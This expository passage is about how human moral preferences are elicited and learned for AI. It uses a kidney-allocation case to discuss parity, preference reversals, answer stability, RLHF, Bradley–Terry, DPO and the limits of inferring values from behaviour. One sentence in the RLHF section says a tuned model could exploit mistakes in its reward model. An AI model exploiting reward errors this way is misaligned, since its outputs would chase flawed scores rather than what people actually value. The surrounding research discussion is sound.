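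These criticisms count against using Centaur as a copy of the human mind, but it can still help researchers find the procedure people use to combine considerations. Its developers showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They gave the records to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted people's choices better than three standard rules, but much worse than Centaur did.

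The researchers therefore looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. For example, the best and worst of four experts might rate one product positively, while everyone except the best expert rates the other positively. The rule picks the second product by three ratings to two, but people sometimes picked the first. When the researchers replaced the strict order of steps with a weighted mixture of the two considerations, the new rule fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better), and people could read it.

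A hospital could use a black box in the same way, to find verdicts that its written account of how assessors decide does not explain. Without more information, Centaur itself would be a poor guide to one particular assessor. Binz and colleagues say that their data include little about differences between individuals and come mostly from Western, educated populations.

### When neither option is better

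Every model so far gives each patient a number, perhaps with some noise. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so these models assume that values compare in the same way. The philosopher Ruth Chang says in an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), that this assumption may hold for lengths and weights but not for values, and that it underlies ethics, law and economics. If Chang is right, an additive model misrepresents some choices whatever weights it uses. This makes more exact Weizenbaum's claim that people can compare apples with oranges without turning both into numbers.

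The main argument in Chang's *The possibility of parity* (2002) uses a small improvement. Suppose the assessor has studied both files and thinks neither patient has the stronger claim. If the claims were exactly equal, slightly strengthening A's claim would make it the stronger one. Now suppose A would gain one more month of life. That is certainly better for A, yet the assessor may still not think A's claim is stronger than B's. In that case the original claims were not equal, although neither was stronger.

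Chang's second argument, the chaining argument, is meant to show that the two claims are comparable. If A would gain only a day of life, B would plainly have the stronger claim, so the two would be comparable. A's gain can then be increased one day at a time until it reaches 12 years. No single day seems enough to make a comparable pair incomparable, so A and B must still be comparable at the end. Chang describes claims as "on a par" when they are comparable but neither is stronger and they are not equal. The chaining argument is weaker than the first, because similar reasoning seems to prove that removing grains one at a time never turns a heap of sand into something else.

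There are also other explanations for the indecision that the small-improvement argument relies on. The assessor may not know which claim is stronger, or "stronger claim" may be too vague to have a definite answer in close cases. In the kidney interviews, some participants who could not decide asked for more information and said it might change their answer, which looks more like ignorance. Chang's argument works only if the assessor would remain undecided even after learning every relevant fact.

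Whichever explanation is right, a computer can use a partial order, which ranks some pairs of patients and leaves others unranked, instead of giving each patient a single number. One way to build such an order is to use a set of weights and rank one patient above another only if every weight in the set gives that patient a higher score. For example, the weight for each year gained or waited could stay at 1, while the weight for each child could be anything from 0 to 2.

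| Change to the files | A's score | B's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 12 to 16 | Unranked |
| A gains one more month | 13.08 | 12 to 16 | Still unranked |
| A gains four more years | 17 | 12 to 16 | A first |
| B gains four fewer years | 13 | 8 to 12 | A first |

The second row has the pattern that Chang's argument requires, so the complaint that a program must treat every undecided pair as equal does not apply to a program that uses sets of weights. The two-stage model is less flexible. If an assessor chose A over B half the time, both with and without A's extra month, the model would have to predict that the assessor would choose the improved A over the original A only half the time, although any sensible assessor would choose the improved A every time.

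Chang could object that this still doesn't capture parity. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang describes a standard view on which the difference between ranked items can always be measured in units of value, and every ranking uses only "better", "worse" and "equally good". Each weight in the set fits this view, so the program represents a dispute among precise scales. Its label "unranked" could mean that two items are on a par, that they are incomparable, or that their ranking is not yet known. This may not matter for the recommendation, since the program would stop at the same pairs in all three cases.

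Somebody also has to choose the set of weights. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives cannot identify incommensurable options. Such an agent can list the options that no other option beats on every objective, as the researchers did with the eight bullets. But that list would include both a patient who would gain 40 years and one who would gain a week but has waited a day longer, and few people would find that choice hard. A narrower set of weights separates the easy cases from the hard ones, but the agent cannot work out from the objectives alone how narrow it should be. The range from 0 to 2 for each child came from outside the files, and a range from 0 to 0.4 would have put A first.

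Even an agent that recognised a hard choice would still have to settle it, which Wang calls the resolution problem. The hospital must give its one kidney to somebody, and it could draw lots between A and B or pass the case to an assessor. Chang believes that a person whose options are on a par can commit to one of them and so create a reason to choose it. A programmer could also write a rule that picks a patient in such cases and treats later cases the same way, but the hospital would then have committed itself when it approved the rule, before anyone had read the two patients' files.

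## How people are asked for their preferences

Before a hospital can approve such a rule or train a program, it has to find out what its assessors prefer or value, by asking them or observing their choices. This is called elicitation. Every method captures only some parts of a judgement, and the way somebody asks can change the answer.

### From ticking a box to thinking aloud

Most researchers who want to train a program on moral judgements use pairwise choices. For example, an assessor sees the files of two patients side by side and answers one question, "Which patient should receive the kidney?"

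| Assessor | Reason | Strength of preference | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B's children need their parent | Strong | None |
| Second | B has waited longer | Slight | Wants to know how ill each patient is |
| Third | Had to pick somebody | None | Cannot say whose claim is stronger |

All three assessors choose B, so the researcher records the same answer three times. The first assessor would switch to A if B had no children and the second would not, but their answers don't show this. The third assessor's guess also looks like a preference. Wang points out that choices rarely show whether someone thinks two options are equal, finds them impossible to compare or is unsure.

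People may have different reasons for favouring a patient who has waited longer. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed people about allocating kidneys, some counted waiting time because a long wait suggested urgent need. Others were thinking of the years a patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve people in order. Only the last reason clearly favours a patient who has waited for years in fairly good health.

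Ratings capture some of the strength of a preference. An assessor might rate B 8 out of 10 and A 6 out of 10, which suggests a moderate preference for B. But some people use the whole scale and others never go below 5, so a two-point gap can reflect a stronger preference in one person than in another.

A trade-off question measures the strength of a preference in the units of the case, such as years gained. The researcher changes one fact until the assessor considers the two claims equal. Suppose the assessor follows the additive model, with weights of 1 for each year gained, *w*₂ for each year waited and *w*₃ for each child. Choosing B over A shows only that 8 + 4*w*₂ + 2*w*₃ > 12 + *w*₂. This simplifies to 3*w*₂ + 2*w*₃ > 4, which many pairs of weights satisfy.

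If the assessor instead says that A would need to gain 15 years to have an equal claim, 3*w*₂ + 2*w*₃ must be exactly 7. If they also say that A would need only 11 years if B had no children, then *w*₂ = 1 and *w*₃ = 2. These two answers fix both weights, provided that the assessor adds up facts in this way and can give such exact figures. Most people in the kidney interviews could not give figures this exact.

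A program can also choose each question based on earlier answers, which researchers call active elicitation. Suppose *w*₂ is known to be 1 and *w*₃ is known to be between 0 and 2. The program could present a version of the case in which A gains 13 years, so that A scores 14 and B scores 12 + 2*w*₃. An assessor who chooses B is giving each child a weight above 1. The program would then raise A's gain to 14 years to test whether the weight is above 1.5. Five answers would narrow the width of the range from 2 to about 0.06. However, one mistaken answer would keep the program searching the wrong half of the range unless its designers had allowed for mistakes.

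In an open interview, people explain their thinking as they go. One of Keswani and colleagues' participants first said that a patient's working hours after a transplant should not matter, but began to treat them as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. Another chose a patient who would gain ten years, because that could be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult", but added that they wouldn't sleep well afterwards. A survey would have recorded only the choice. Six of the 20 participants expressed uncertainty about their judgements.

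In the interviews, participants also expressed preferences about who should decide. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of a computer doing "the cold math" so that they would not have to feel guilty, while another was frightened by the idea of decisions without empathy. Asking people to choose between patient A and patient B, however many times, would not have revealed either view, but interviews are slow and expensive.

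### When the question changes the answer

All these methods seem to assume that the assessor already has a preference. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested that assumption in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, using pairs of bets such as this one.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
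| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

Researchers asked 173 students which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If both answers came from one stable utility for each bet, the students would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen.

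Many students chose the safe bet and then asked for more money for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. The students were not indifferent between the bets, since those who reversed had rated their original preference about as strong as those who did not (3.10 against 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4).

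Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. Starting from $16 therefore leads to a higher price than starting from $4. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. In a second experiment, the relative size of the prizes affected only people's prices, and the difference in possible losses affected only their choices.

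People also reversed their preferences when they gambled with their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes a game that 44 people completed in a Las Vegas casino, run by a professional dealer. When players had chosen the safer of two favourable bets, they put a higher price on the long shot in 185 of 229 cases (81%). When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet in 25 of 255 cases (10%). If the reversals were careless mistakes, the two rates should have been more similar.

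Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets on all three occasions. Each time, he had priced that bet at 400 points, but he had priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices. If he had been asked only to choose or only to set prices, his preferences would have looked consistent.

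The psychologists suggested that people give extra weight to information in the same units as their answer. If that applies to decisions about kidneys, assessors who answer a trade-off question in years of life may give years more weight than they would in a straight choice. The weights of 1 and 2 calculated above would then partly reflect how the question was asked, and asking more assessors the same question would not remove the effect. A hospital could ask in several ways and see where the answers differ, but somebody would still have to decide which way of asking to trust.

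### Changing an answer about a kidney

People also answer the same question differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients sometimes swapped left to right and the facts in a new order. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, after excluding anyone who had answered fewer than 300 questions.

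In one pair from the second study, one patient would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The other would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time.

In that study, an average of 12% to 14% of a person's answers on the three contested pairs differed from their usual answer, compared with 1% or less on the three clear pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

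The best explanation the researchers found for the changes was that some choices were close. They estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, and people changed their answers more often when the two patients' total scores were nearly equal. Haste does not seem to explain the changes. In the contested pair just described, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. Accidental choices are also unlikely, because people had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

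Active elicitation deliberately asks people about close calls, because their answers reveal the most about how much weight they give each consideration. This is awkward because people also give their least stable answers to these questions.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. The small gap overstates how much one person's answers varied between sessions relative to the differences between people, because the single-session models had less data than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. Even when the answers followed a perfectly consistent rule, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

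### Noise or learning

Whether a changed answer is a problem depends on why it changed. Suppose two assessors compare A and B in ten sessions.

| Assessor | Answers in order |
|---|---|
| First | B A B B B A B B A B |
| Second | A A A B B B B B B B |

Each chose B seven times, so both are 70% stable by Boerstler and colleagues' measure. The first assessor's changes look like noise around a preference for B, and averaging would reduce their effect. The second may have learned something after the third session, such as how hard a long wait on dialysis can be. If so, averaging would include a view the assessor has given up.

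The order of the answers alone does not prove learning. The second assessor might have grown tired and, to save effort, begun to pick whoever had waited longer. The evidence for learning would be stronger if the assessor could name the consideration that changed their mind and still preferred the later answer after seeing both. The four people who changed their minds in the kidney interviews gave reasons as they did so, which looks more like learning than noise.

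Boerstler and colleagues raise another possibility, that someone who thinks two patients have equal claims may pick different ones on different days without changing how they decide. But the choice matters to the patients, and a hospital might prefer to draw lots openly rather than leave it to an assessor's passing mood.

Asking people again on other days will reduce the noise in their answers. Changes that come from learning are harder to handle because nobody knows when a person has finished learning. The assessor who changed their mind after three sessions might change it again after meeting a patient like A.

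### Measuring strength and attention

A pairwise choice doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option, and some researchers try to infer this without asking more questions. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the observation that people often decide faster when their preference is strong. Its method sorts a person's choices from fastest to slowest and trains a model to rate the two options further apart when the choice was faster. It can compare times only within one person's answers, because some people are generally slower than others.

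With simulated response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match a standard model that ignores strength of preference. It failed with real response times from 227 crowdworkers who judged pairs of chatbot answers. Their times were no use as a sign of how strong a preference was, perhaps because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices while they were being timed. Using the workers' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" improved accuracy on a separate test by 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

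Agreement among the four people who had judged each pair worked better, with a gain of 3 points. But agreement doesn't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. All four might slightly prefer B, or they might split evenly because two feel strongly about the children and two about the extra years.

An even split may also mean that people have missed something. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models a choice as depending on the real difference in value between two options multiplied by the attention people pay to it. Leaving aside any habit of favouring one side, the probability of choosing the better option is

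P = σ(attention × difference)

where σ is the S-shaped function from the two-stage model of kidney choices. If the difference is 0.2 and attention is 1, the product is 0.2 and people choose the better option 55% of the time. If the difference is 2 and attention is 0.1, the product and the percentage are the same. In a hospital, the first case might be two patients with nearly equal claims. The second might be a decisive test result on page nine of a file that few assessors finish. More choices of the same kind would measure the 55% more precisely without showing which case it was.

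Xing looked for the missing information in an existing experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but the response time carried some. However, this was a simple visual task with a known right answer, and people looked at both bars. Someone comparing long documents may decide quickly and confidently without reading them to the end, so a fast choice may not indicate a large difference.

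A hospital could still use response times to decide what to ask again, by returning to the cases where an assessor hesitated and finding out why. Pointing out the test result and seeing whether the choice changes would be a better way to detect missed information.

### Asking for values, or simulating the person

A developer can ask people for their reasons instead of guessing them from their choices. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman did this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot interviewed people about how an AI model should respond in a difficult situation, such as when a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. It asked follow-up questions until it could write a short "values card" describing what the person thought worth paying attention to. Participants then judged whether moving from one card's value to another's would make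 somebody wiser in that situation.

In a trial of this process with 500 Americans, 89% felt that it had represented them well. An assessor's card might refer to "whether anybody depends on this patient for daily care", which is more useful for a new case than the answer "B". But people can feel well represented by an inaccurate description. A fluent chatbot might offer an assessor a better-sounding reason than the one they had, and the assessor might happily accept it.

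Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to infer values from what people do. Their algorithms learn what each value means in a given setting, and then how much weight an individual gives it. They have tested the approach only on simulated firefighters and drivers. The approach assumes that each person's weights are fixed, so it would describe many of the people in the kidney interviews inaccurately.

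A more ambitious plan is to interview someone once and then put further questions to a simulation of them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript separately and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. On a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing those answers.

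Later tests of such "digital twins" were less encouraging. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people with their twins in 19 studies, having built each twin from the person's earlier answers to a long series of questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's. Detailed personal information helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of each person's exact answers. These twins were not built from two-hour interviews, so the results do not directly contradict Park's, but they make it risky to assume that a twin will do well on new questions.

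A simulated assessor would also keep the views the real one held on the day of the interview. If the real assessor changed their mind after talking to patients, the hospital would have to interview them again to find out.

### Whether preferences are too thin

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that better measurement would not solve the main problem. It calls preference a "thin" concept because a preference ranks one option above another without giving a reason. Concepts such as health and helpfulness are "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. On this view, people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so a developer who models only the preferences will often be wrong about new kinds of cases.

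For example, suppose two assessors have made identical choices, always favouring patients with young children, and then meet a patient who looks after a frail parent. One assessor favoured the earlier patients because young children cannot look after themselves, and so gives the frail parent the same weight. The other was thinking of the lasting harm of losing a parent in childhood, and so gives the frail parent much less weight.

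Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The assessor first evaluates the patients separately on each value, such as need, benefit and fairness. The assessor then weighs those evaluations against each other as far as possible, which may leave some patients unranked, and finally decides. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this criticism and adds that current training methods treat preferences as if they were uniform and never changed.

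Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate, rather than anyone's preferences. Wang objects that two such standards can also conflict without either being stronger. A transplant assessor's role requires both doing the most good and treating patients fairly, and these requirements conflict in the case of A and B.

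Defenders of preferences can reply that choices are the most measurable evidence. Researchers can count them, repeat them and test a model against choices it was not fitted to, while stated reasons are harder to check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that utility functions are useful as compact summaries, and that any practical replacement would also have to be compact.

A researcher can use choices to test the reasons people give. If an assessor says that a patient's children matter because they cannot look after themselves, the researcher can predict that a frail parent who depends on the patient will matter too. To test this, the researcher can offer a choice between two patients who differ only in whether they have such a parent. If the assessor ignores the parent, either the stated reason was incomplete or the assessor has just discovered an exception to it, and the researcher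 will have to ask which.

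## How a model is tuned to preferences, and what the data leave undetermined

Developers who tune a language model seldom ask people for their reasons. They usually collect a large number of choices and train on those alone. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual steps:

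1. Developers train the model on good sample answers, which gives them a starting model.
2. The starting model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the answer they prefer.
3. The developers fit a reward model to those choices. A reward model gives any answer a score.
4. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

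In the kidney case, the prompt would contain both patients' files. Real answers would be several paragraphs long, but suppose the only two possible answers are "recommend A" and "recommend B".

### Turning choices into scores

Most developers connect choices to scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(people choose B over A) = exp(*r*(*x*, B)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, A)) + exp(*r*(*x*, B))] = σ(*r*(*x*, B) − *r*(*x*, A))

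Here *x* is the prompt, *r*(*x*, B) is the score of answer B, and exp(*z*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *z*. The function σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)) is the same S-shaped function as in the two-stage model of kidney choices. The prediction depends only on *d*, the gap between the two scores. If each year gained, year waited and child is worth one point, patient A scores 13 and patient B scores 14. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that people choose B 73% of the time. The Elo formula for chess players is the same except for its scale, on which this gap would be about 174 points.

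A developer knows the choices and has to work backwards to the scores. To do this, the developer adjusts the reward model to make its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the choices, as small as possible:

loss = −average of log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l))

In each comparison, *y*_w is the answer the person chose and *y*_l is the answer they rejected. The logarithm is natural. Suppose 73 of 100 choices favour B.

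| Gap between B's score and A's | Predicted share for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.67 |

Training therefore brings the gap to about 1. In practice, the reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so it can score answers nobody has compared.

Comparisons can show how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, but not how good either answer is, because adding 10 to both scores would leave every prediction unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of an engine that its owner can keep or replace, at low or high mileage. The owner's preferences show the difference in value between keeping and replacing the engine at each mileage, but not whether the owner is better off with low mileage than with high. A hospital choosing between two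 patients doesn't need this missing information, but it could not use the same scores to decide whether the patients in one pair were worse off than those in another.

### Training on the scores without drifting too far

The language model is then trained to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × D(π, π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the tuned model's answers to them. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the starting model. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures drift from the starting model as the average of log[π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)] over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The developer sets β, which determines how heavily drift is penalized.

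For example, suppose the starting model recommends B 40% of the time, B scores 1, A scores 0 and β is 0.5.

| How often the tuned model recommends B | Average score | Drift | Score minus 0.5 × drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (unchanged) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 83% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

The best result is at 83%. In general, the best possible model is

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

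where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rawat describes the starting model as a prior opinion, which the scores then revise as evidence would. The penalty also keeps the model close to the kind of answers that people compared, because further away it could exploit mistakes in the reward model.

If the developer lowers β to 0.2, the best model recommends B 99% of the time, although assessors chose B 73% of the time. That would be an improvement if the other 27% of choices were mistakes. If they came from assessors with a different view of what matters, the tuned model's recommendations would almost never reflect that view.

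### Dropping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best model to give the score:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π\*(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

The term with *Z*(*x*) would take a great deal of computation, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer. But the term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. In the example, the model went from recommending B 40% of the time to 83%, so the remaining part of B's score is 0.5 × log(0.83/0.40), or about 0.37. For A it is 0.5 × log(0.17/0.60), or about −0.63. The gap is again 1, as expected.

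A developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the loss:

DPO loss = −average of log σ(β log[π(*y*_w|*x*) / π_ref(*y*_w|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*_l|*x*) / π_ref(*y*_l|*x*)])

Training makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model. The adjustments are largest for pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual method at summarising text and answering single questions. DPO is simpler to run, but it relies on the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it cannot recover anything they leave out.

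### Three ways to reach 73%

Many researchers interpret the formula as a description of human error. On this view, B is the better answer, and people sometimes choose A by mistake, more often when the scores are close. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates human choices this way, multiplying the gap between the scores by a number that represents people's reliability. Zero makes their choices random, and a very large number makes them perfect.

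But the same 73% can arise in other ways. Every assessor might waver, choosing B 73% of the time. Or 73% of them might always choose B and 27% always choose A. Or 46% might always choose B, while the other 54% think neither patient has the stronger claim and choose at random because the form requires an answer. Half of their choices would go to B, adding 27% to the 46% and making 73%.

Identifiability means that enough data of the available kind could single out one explanation from its rivals. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two options cannot do this here. However many such choices the hospital collects, it can learn nothing from them about the disagreement except the share of people who choose B.

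The hospital would have to collect different data. It could ask the same assessor twice and add a box for "neither has the stronger claim".

| What the assessors are like | Choose B | Two assessors disagree | One assessor gives two different answers | Tick "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All waver | 73% | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| Lasting split | 73% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Some toss a coin | 73% | 39% | 27% | 54% |

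Saravanan and colleagues proved that the gap between the third and fourth columns measures lasting disagreement. In simulations, they had a program decide whether to average out the disagreement, tailor its answers to different people or ask for more information. With only anonymous choices, the program did little better than guessing. It reliably picked the right response only when it had both repeated questions and an option to abstain.

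The method assumes that only a lasting view links an assessor's two answers. An assessor who remembers the earlier answer and repeats it for consistency would seem to have a firmer view than they do. Spacing the questions over several days, as Boerstler and colleagues did with their kidney patients, should reduce this problem.

The hospital's next step depends on which explanation is correct. If all the assessors waver, averaging their answers is sensible. If they are split, the hospital has to decide how to treat a minority who sincerely disagree. If many see no difference, it might draw lots. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related result about DPO by Chidambaram and colleagues. When groups have systematically different preferences and nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, it can be impossible to recover each group's preferences from paired choices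 alone.

When people disagree about which chatbot answer is better, the reason is often more than a careless mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections of judgements in which several people compared each pair of answers. The judges' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of the disagreements and found that judges often differed over how long an answer should be or how to interpret a vague request. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24% of the sampled disagreements, respectively.

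Standard reward models separated the two answers' scores about as widely when people disagreed as when they agreed. One leading model, Skywork-Reward, gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning when nobody had rejected the majority's choice, and 76% when most people had called the answers a tie. Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They could train it only because they had obtained each person's judgements, which the original collections had released in combined form.

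### Values or mistakes

Even if a hospital knew what one assessor would recommend for every possible pair of patients, it might still not know what the assessor values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treated behaviour as the product of a person's values and a decision procedure that turns those values into choices. The procedure includes all the person's biases. They proved that any behaviour is compatible with any values, given a suitable decision procedure.

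For example, at least three explanations fit an assessor who recommends B.

| What the assessor values | How the assessor decides | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| B getting the kidney | Pursues the goal perfectly | B |
| A getting the kidney | Always picks the worst way to pursue the goal | B |
| Nothing | Picks B whatever the goal | B |

The same reversal works for a lifetime of decisions. If someone takes any realistic account of the assessor and reverses both the values and the decision procedure, the new account predicts exactly the same behaviour. More observations cannot show which account is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assumed from the start that the observer could already predict everything the person does.

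Preferring simpler explanations wouldn't help a program rule out the perfect failure, however ridiculous that explanation seems. Scientists often choose between theories this way, using a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an explanation. By this measure, all three explanations in the table are about as simple as any explanation can be, because each needs only a description of the behaviour plus a few instructions. Reversing a realistic account adds only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity is no reason to prefer the realistic account to its opposite either.

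They also argued that the realistic account would be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe people's mistakes in detail. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is in each case. The claim that the realistic account is longer is a conjecture, but the existence of simple, absurd accounts follows mathematically for any reasonable programming language.

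If the aim is only to predict the assessor, it doesn't matter which explanation a program adopts. The online post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about scientific theories. If two theories make identical predictions, no data will favour one over the other, and either will do for prediction. But a program that acts on the assessor's behalf must identify the assessor's values correctly. If it wrongly concluded that the assessor wanted A to have the kidney but kept failing to bring that about, it would give the kidney to A.

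People nevertheless infer each other's values every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They called these "normative assumptions" and argued that nobody can learn them from behaviour alone. Interviewing people about their values does not avoid the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. The interviewer has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth.

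The Bradley–Terry formula makes one such assumption, that the option people choose more often is the better one. This rules out people who consistently choose the worse option. Findings from psychology can narrow the possibilities further. For example, Owain Evans and colleagues built programs that infer what people want while allowing for particular weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning.

The resulting values are only as accurate as these assumptions. A program that assumes people make only random mistakes will interpret any repeated mistake as a preference. The assumptions also vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the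 other side. A program that asked the assessor which of their past decisions were mistakes might therefore get different answers at different times.

A human who infers someone's values from their behaviour has the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer human judges to computers. A developer can also give a program many of the assumptions that people share, for instance by training it on human writing, which is full of remarks about what was a mistake and what was worth doing. But the result shows that a program cannot work out people's values from data on their behaviour alone, however much it has, so someone has to choose the assumptions or whose writing to trust.

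### Pity as a value or as an error

Whether an assessor's pity is treated as part of their values or as an error depends on the assumptions chosen. Suppose assessors choose B 73% of the time when B has two children and 27% of the time when the children are removed from the file. Two explanations could account for the difference: the assessors' values could give B one point for each child, or their values could give the children no weight while pity biases them toward B by one point per child.

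| Explanation | A's real claim | B's real claim | Assessors choose B, with children | Assessors choose B, without children | Patient to recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pity reflects a value | 13 | 14 | 73% | 27% | B |
| Pity is an error | 13 | 12 | 73% | 27% | A |

The two explanations predict the same choices by the assessors for every pair of patients, but they lead to opposite recommendations. A mixture of the two is also possible and would produce the same choices. B should get the kidney if each child's real value is more than half a point, and A should get it if the value is less.

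Standard preference tuning treats pity as a value without anyone deciding that it should. A reward model learns to reward whatever consistently shifts people's choices, so it would treat pity for the children and a grudge against smokers the same way. It would also learn from the verdicts people gave on one clinic's files when they were irritable on Fridays, which almost everybody would call errors.

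A hospital could try to separate values from errors by asking the assessors again a day later, when the pity has faded. If they then chose A, that would suggest pity had misled them, but only on the assumption that people judge better when calm. That assumption is not always safe, since the card players with prefrontal damage are some evidence against counting all emotion as error. The hospital could instead ask the assessors whether they stand by the influence of their pity. This relies on what they endorse on reflection, which seems to me more defensible, but it is still an assumption about whose judgement counts.

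### What reward models have learned

Researchers can also examine a finished reward model directly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 for some models and 256,000 for others, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two models from the same developer gave their highest scores to different words, "LOVE" and "freedom".

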